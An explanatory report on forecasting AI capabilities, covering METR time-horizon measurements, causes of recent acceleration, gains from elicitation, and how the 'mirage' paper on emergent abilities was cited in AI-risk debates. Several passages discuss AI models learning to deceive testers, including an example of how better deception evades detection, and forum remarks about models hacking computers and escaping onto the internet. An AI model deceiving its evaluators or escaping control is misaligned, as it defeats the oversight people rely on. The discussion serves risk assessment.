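In January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, which Cotra raised in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But the confidence interval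 on that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, since the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By November, Kinniment and colleagues found public models reaching up to 27 hours on the new tasks. The January forecast may have been better than Cotra came to think, though the change of tasks makes it hard to be sure.

To extend a trend after its slope has changed, a forecaster needs to know why it changed. METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026), but it had no decisive evidence of the cause (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*,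 2026).

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suspects a simpler cause. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. If so, the new pace could hold steady, whereas progress could keep accelerating if AI research assistants caused the change. Both explanations fit past progress about equally well.

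Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks both causes contributed. Davidson argues that some of the speed-up came from each unit of research effort yielding more progress than before, as happened with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. This matters for Google DeepMind's assumption because the slope can then change even when the horizontal axis shows inputs instead of dates. The company would count a drastic enough acceleration of this kind as a jump, but doesn't specify how large it would have to be.

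### Gains without a larger model

A model's abilities can still change after its main training run ends, because they also depend on elicitation, the prompting, tools and further training that people use to bring out what a model can do. For example, before METR measures a model's time horizon, it uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work in many steps. A poor scaffold would make the model look weaker than it is.

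The mirage paper does not address better elicitation, because Schaeffer and colleagues rescored fixed outputs. Better elicitation changes the outputs, so it can make a model more reliable at each step of a long task without making it larger.

Further training can make a pretrained model much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3, on its high setting, scores 2.51. The best models improve by 0.55 units a year on that scale, so the gap equals about 16 months of their progress.

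OpenAI's newly published figures show the same pattern over a longer period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that loss then began to fall quickly in 2026, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change of pace. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which pretraining loss does not measure.

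Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The mirage paper derives accuracy from loss, and loss from model size, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, which was OpenAI's main source of progress for almost three years.

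Academic studies of emergence often use the same scaffold for every model. Google DeepMind says in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that including improvements in scaffolds and later training might reveal larger jumps. A laboratory can decide when to use a new technique of its own, but it can't control when outsiders discover one that works on models already on the market. Users could then suddenly gain abilities that no safety test has covered.

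## How has the paper been used in arguments about AI risk?

People began citing the mirage paper in arguments about AI risk within days of its release in April 2023. Several claimed more than its evidence supports, and its lead author was one of the first to do so.

### Reassurance that danger will be visible

On 8 May 2023 Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published a news article about the paper, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*. The article opened with the fear that enlarging a model could produce something unpredictable and malevolent. It mentioned an open letter, signed by more than 1,000 technology leaders, that called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and warned of models with "emergent capabilities". Schaeffer told HAI that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable emergence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI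 that can match people at most intellectual work, might still have huge consequences, Schaeffer said, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The article concluded that nobody needs to worry about creating AGI by accident.

The paper doesn't support that conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues expressly left open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities. They also studied arithmetic, BIG-Bench tasks and images, where researchers can define partial credit, but nobody has an agreed score for general intelligence, let alone one that shows how close a model is to reaching it. In his other remark to HAI, Schaeffer said more carefully that "we don't have evidence" that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts, which is much weaker than having evidence that no jumps will happen.

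Whether people could see AGI coming would also depend on their access to AI models. Schaeffer and colleagues end their paper by warning that it harms science when companies keep models and their outputs private. If a company's unreleased models were improving steadily towards a dangerous ability, outsiders would not see the improvement.

Koyejo, the paper's senior author, was more guarded in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, saying that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Koyejo added that strong claims of emergence have as much to do with measurement as with what the models are doing. By 2024, Koyejo and Schaeffer were investigating why such predictions had proved so difficult.

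Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent teacher of machine learning, took broader reassurance from the paper in a letter to readers, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024). He describes a game of hide-and-seek in which a five-year-old girl told her three-year-old brother to say she was in the bathroom while she hid in the closet, but her whispering and giggling gave the plan away. Ng expects AI to learn deception just as gradually, so people will see it coming and have "plenty of time to stop it".

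Ng explains the paper's argument correctly, comparing an all-or-nothing metric to a combination lock that opens only when every digit is right. But the paper covers past test scores, and Ng extends it to harmful abilities in general. The paper also has no evidence for Ng's assumptions that people will notice an ability that grows gradually and will then be able to stop it.

Ng makes the first of these conditional on developers continuing to monitor and red-team their systems (attack them on purpose to find faults). Yet one of the letter's examples shows that gradual progress can still surprise people. The Go program AlphaGo surprised the public by beating the champion Lee Sedol, although Ng considers it the product of many years of gradual improvement.

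Deception is especially hard to measure because a model that gets better at it also gets harder to catch. Suppose testers catch 90 of a model's 100 attempts to deceive them, but only 10 of its successor's 100 attempts. They would record a large fall in deception, although the newer model succeeded nine times as often.

Even if testers notice a dangerous ability growing, they may have little time to act, and Ng does not estimate how much. Stopping it would also require a company to hold back a valuable product, perhaps while its competitors carried on.

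### A letter from Congress

The paper came up in Congress in a dispute about research funding. An executive order of October 2023 had established an AI safety institute at NIST, the US standards agency, and the institute planned to fund outside research. On 14 December, six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chairman and its senior Democrat, wrote to NIST's director about how it would award the money.

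The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, one of the signatories, published extracts from the letter the next day in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). The members complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revision after expert criticism. They asked NIST to hold the researchers it funded to the same standards as other federally funded scientists. To support their case that NIST should be careful about whose work it funded, they cited an analysis that had found emergent capabilities and that had, they wrote, been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

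The letter's footnotes pair the mirage paper with *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers studied an early version of GPT-4. Schaeffer and colleagues do not analyse or cite it. Their method would not have suited that study, because it compares scores across models of different sizes, and the Microsoft team mainly described what one model could do.

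CSET instead identifies the letter's target as the 2022 paper on emergent abilities by Wei and colleagues. That paper would have been a better match, because Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyse examples from it. But "debunked" would still be too strong, since they wrote only that the abilities reported in earlier work "might likely be a mirage". The episode is also a poor example of a field ignoring criticism, because Wei and colleagues published in a peer-reviewed journal and their critics won an award at a leading conference.

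In the published extracts, the members discussed research standards and did not claim that dangerous abilities would arrive gradually. They came close to the paper's advice about choosing metrics when they warned that developing tests with appropriate metrics for successive generations of language models "could itself take years". If so, NIST would lack good early-warning measures in the meantime.

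Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, misread the paper in the opposite direction. Nolfi cites the mirage paper for the concern that larger models could acquire dangerous capabilities without warning if nobody can predict what they will be able to do. That concern appears only in the paper's introduction, where Schaeffer and colleagues describe what earlier findings seemed to imply before disputing those findings. Nolfi also credits Wei and colleagues with showing that sharp transitions depend on the metric, although Wei and colleagues had judged that explanation incomplete.

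### Advice to governments

In its explainer, written partly for policymakers, CSET is more cautious than HAI or Ng. It credits scaling laws and continuous metrics with improving prediction, but warns that serious gaps remain and that nobody can predict an ability they did not think to measure. CSET also cites forecasting competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt. In 2021, the forecasters greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks a year later. Their next forecasts were much more accurate, which is encouraging but too short a record to rely on.

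Testing a finished model doesn't solve the problem. According to CSET, researchers took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and run the RAND trials on biological weapons. A model may also have an ability that testers fail to bring out. CSET therefore recommends much more research on prediction and measurement.

CSET overstates what the mirage paper showed when it says the Stanford researchers could use their smooth metric to "directly predict" the jumps in the original scores. The Stanford researchers had only rescored existing models, and CSET itself notes that researchers devised the alternative metrics after discovering the jumps.

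A series of international reports chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has treated the predictability of AI capabilities as an open question since 2024. In the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), 75 experts, including nominees of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, cite the mirage paper for the finding that some abilities appear more gradually under continuous metrics. They infer that abilities which now seem sudden "may turn out to be predictable further in advance". The paper supports about that much. The experts leave open whether anyone will be able to predict the abilities of new models, and how far ahead.

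In January 2025 the next edition noted some progress in predicting emergent abilities and attributed part of the disagreement to differing definitions. Some researchers call an ability emergent only if it appears suddenly or unpredictably. Others use the word for any ability that nobody designed but that appears as models grow, which could include abilities that are easy to forecast.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers cannot yet determine whether new methods will make emergent abilities easier to forecast. It cites the mirage paper among the works in a continuing disagreement about how unpredictable jumps in capability are.

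Their example of a jump has also changed. In 2024, the example was models above a certain size being able to add large numbers when told to work step by step. The 2026 version emphasises the instruction, with performance jumping once people prompted models to work that way. That makes it an example of better elicitation, which the mirage paper does not address.

The 2026 report also warns that even if benchmark scores were easy to predict, real-world effects would remain highly uncertain. Governments could underestimate abilities that emerge quickly, or overreact to technical advances that have little practical use. The report therefore advises planning for several scenarios.

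Surveys written for researchers reach similar conclusions. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) presents both sides of the dispute and calls emergent abilities "disconcerting from a risk assessment perspective" either way, because they may be so hard to forecast. It calls for research on how to divide an ability into parts and whether those parts would reveal the scale at which a model learns the whole. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. They suggest using continuous metrics to check whether a reported jump is robust, but say researchers still cannot tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

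### Objections about prediction

Other critics accept that scoring matters but deny that the paper makes abilities predictable. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," Li said. The objection is stronger for tasks such as hacking than for sums, where the length of the answer is known.

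Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, praised the paper for separating the parts of a multistep task, but told Quanta that "we can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage". He said that jumps also occur with continuous metrics and with predictions of a single step. The thresholds that Du and colleagues found support this. Xia Hu of Rice University thought that larger models would inevitably borrow knowledge from other tasks, so a change of metric might not explain away their jumps. Rescoring old models cannot settle this conjecture about future ones.

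On 2 May 2023, Matthew Barnett posted a link to the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues on LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI safety. One commenter quoted an imaginary conversation with a forecaster who extends a graph of perplexity, a measure that falls as loss falls. When the forecaster is asked at what point a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, he or she can only offer to extend the graph further. The commenter added that nobody knows the perplexity at which a model could develop new pathogens.

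A defender of the paper replied that researchers could plausibly design a good benchmark for hacking and then, with the right adjustment for how it was scored, predict the scale at which a model would reach any given level of performance. The first commenter had never seen this approach succeed, and said that scores on past benchmarks had either improved unevenly or stopped tracking the real task at an unexpected time, but gave no detailed examples. The defender's explanation was that few people had tried to build good benchmarks for abilities such as hacking.

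Another critic in the discussion of Schaeffer and colleagues' paper raised the same hindsight objection as Google DeepMind and added that testers had chosen accuracy before they knew how the results would look. The defender answered that partial credit is a natural idea, and predicted that progress on most benchmarks would stay smooth when measured by edit distance and the Brier score. The critic later asked what these metrics had successfully predicted in two and a half years.

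Later research gives both the critic and the defender some support. The Brier score has a poor record on multiple-choice tests, which supports the critic. The hint-based forecasts by van Adrichem and colleagues support the defender by showing that prediction from weak models is sometimes possible, though they used neither of the metrics the defender had in mind.

One commenter drew a practical lesson that fits the paper better than Ng's reassurance does. People might survive an AI that could design 90% of a pathogen but be killed by one that could design all of it. The commenter therefore recommended that testers look for continuous measures that track such abilities before they are complete, use larger test sets, and test more large models. The commenter expected good measures to be hard to design, but thought it would be a mistake to assume deception will emerge unpredictably and give up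 on forecasting it.
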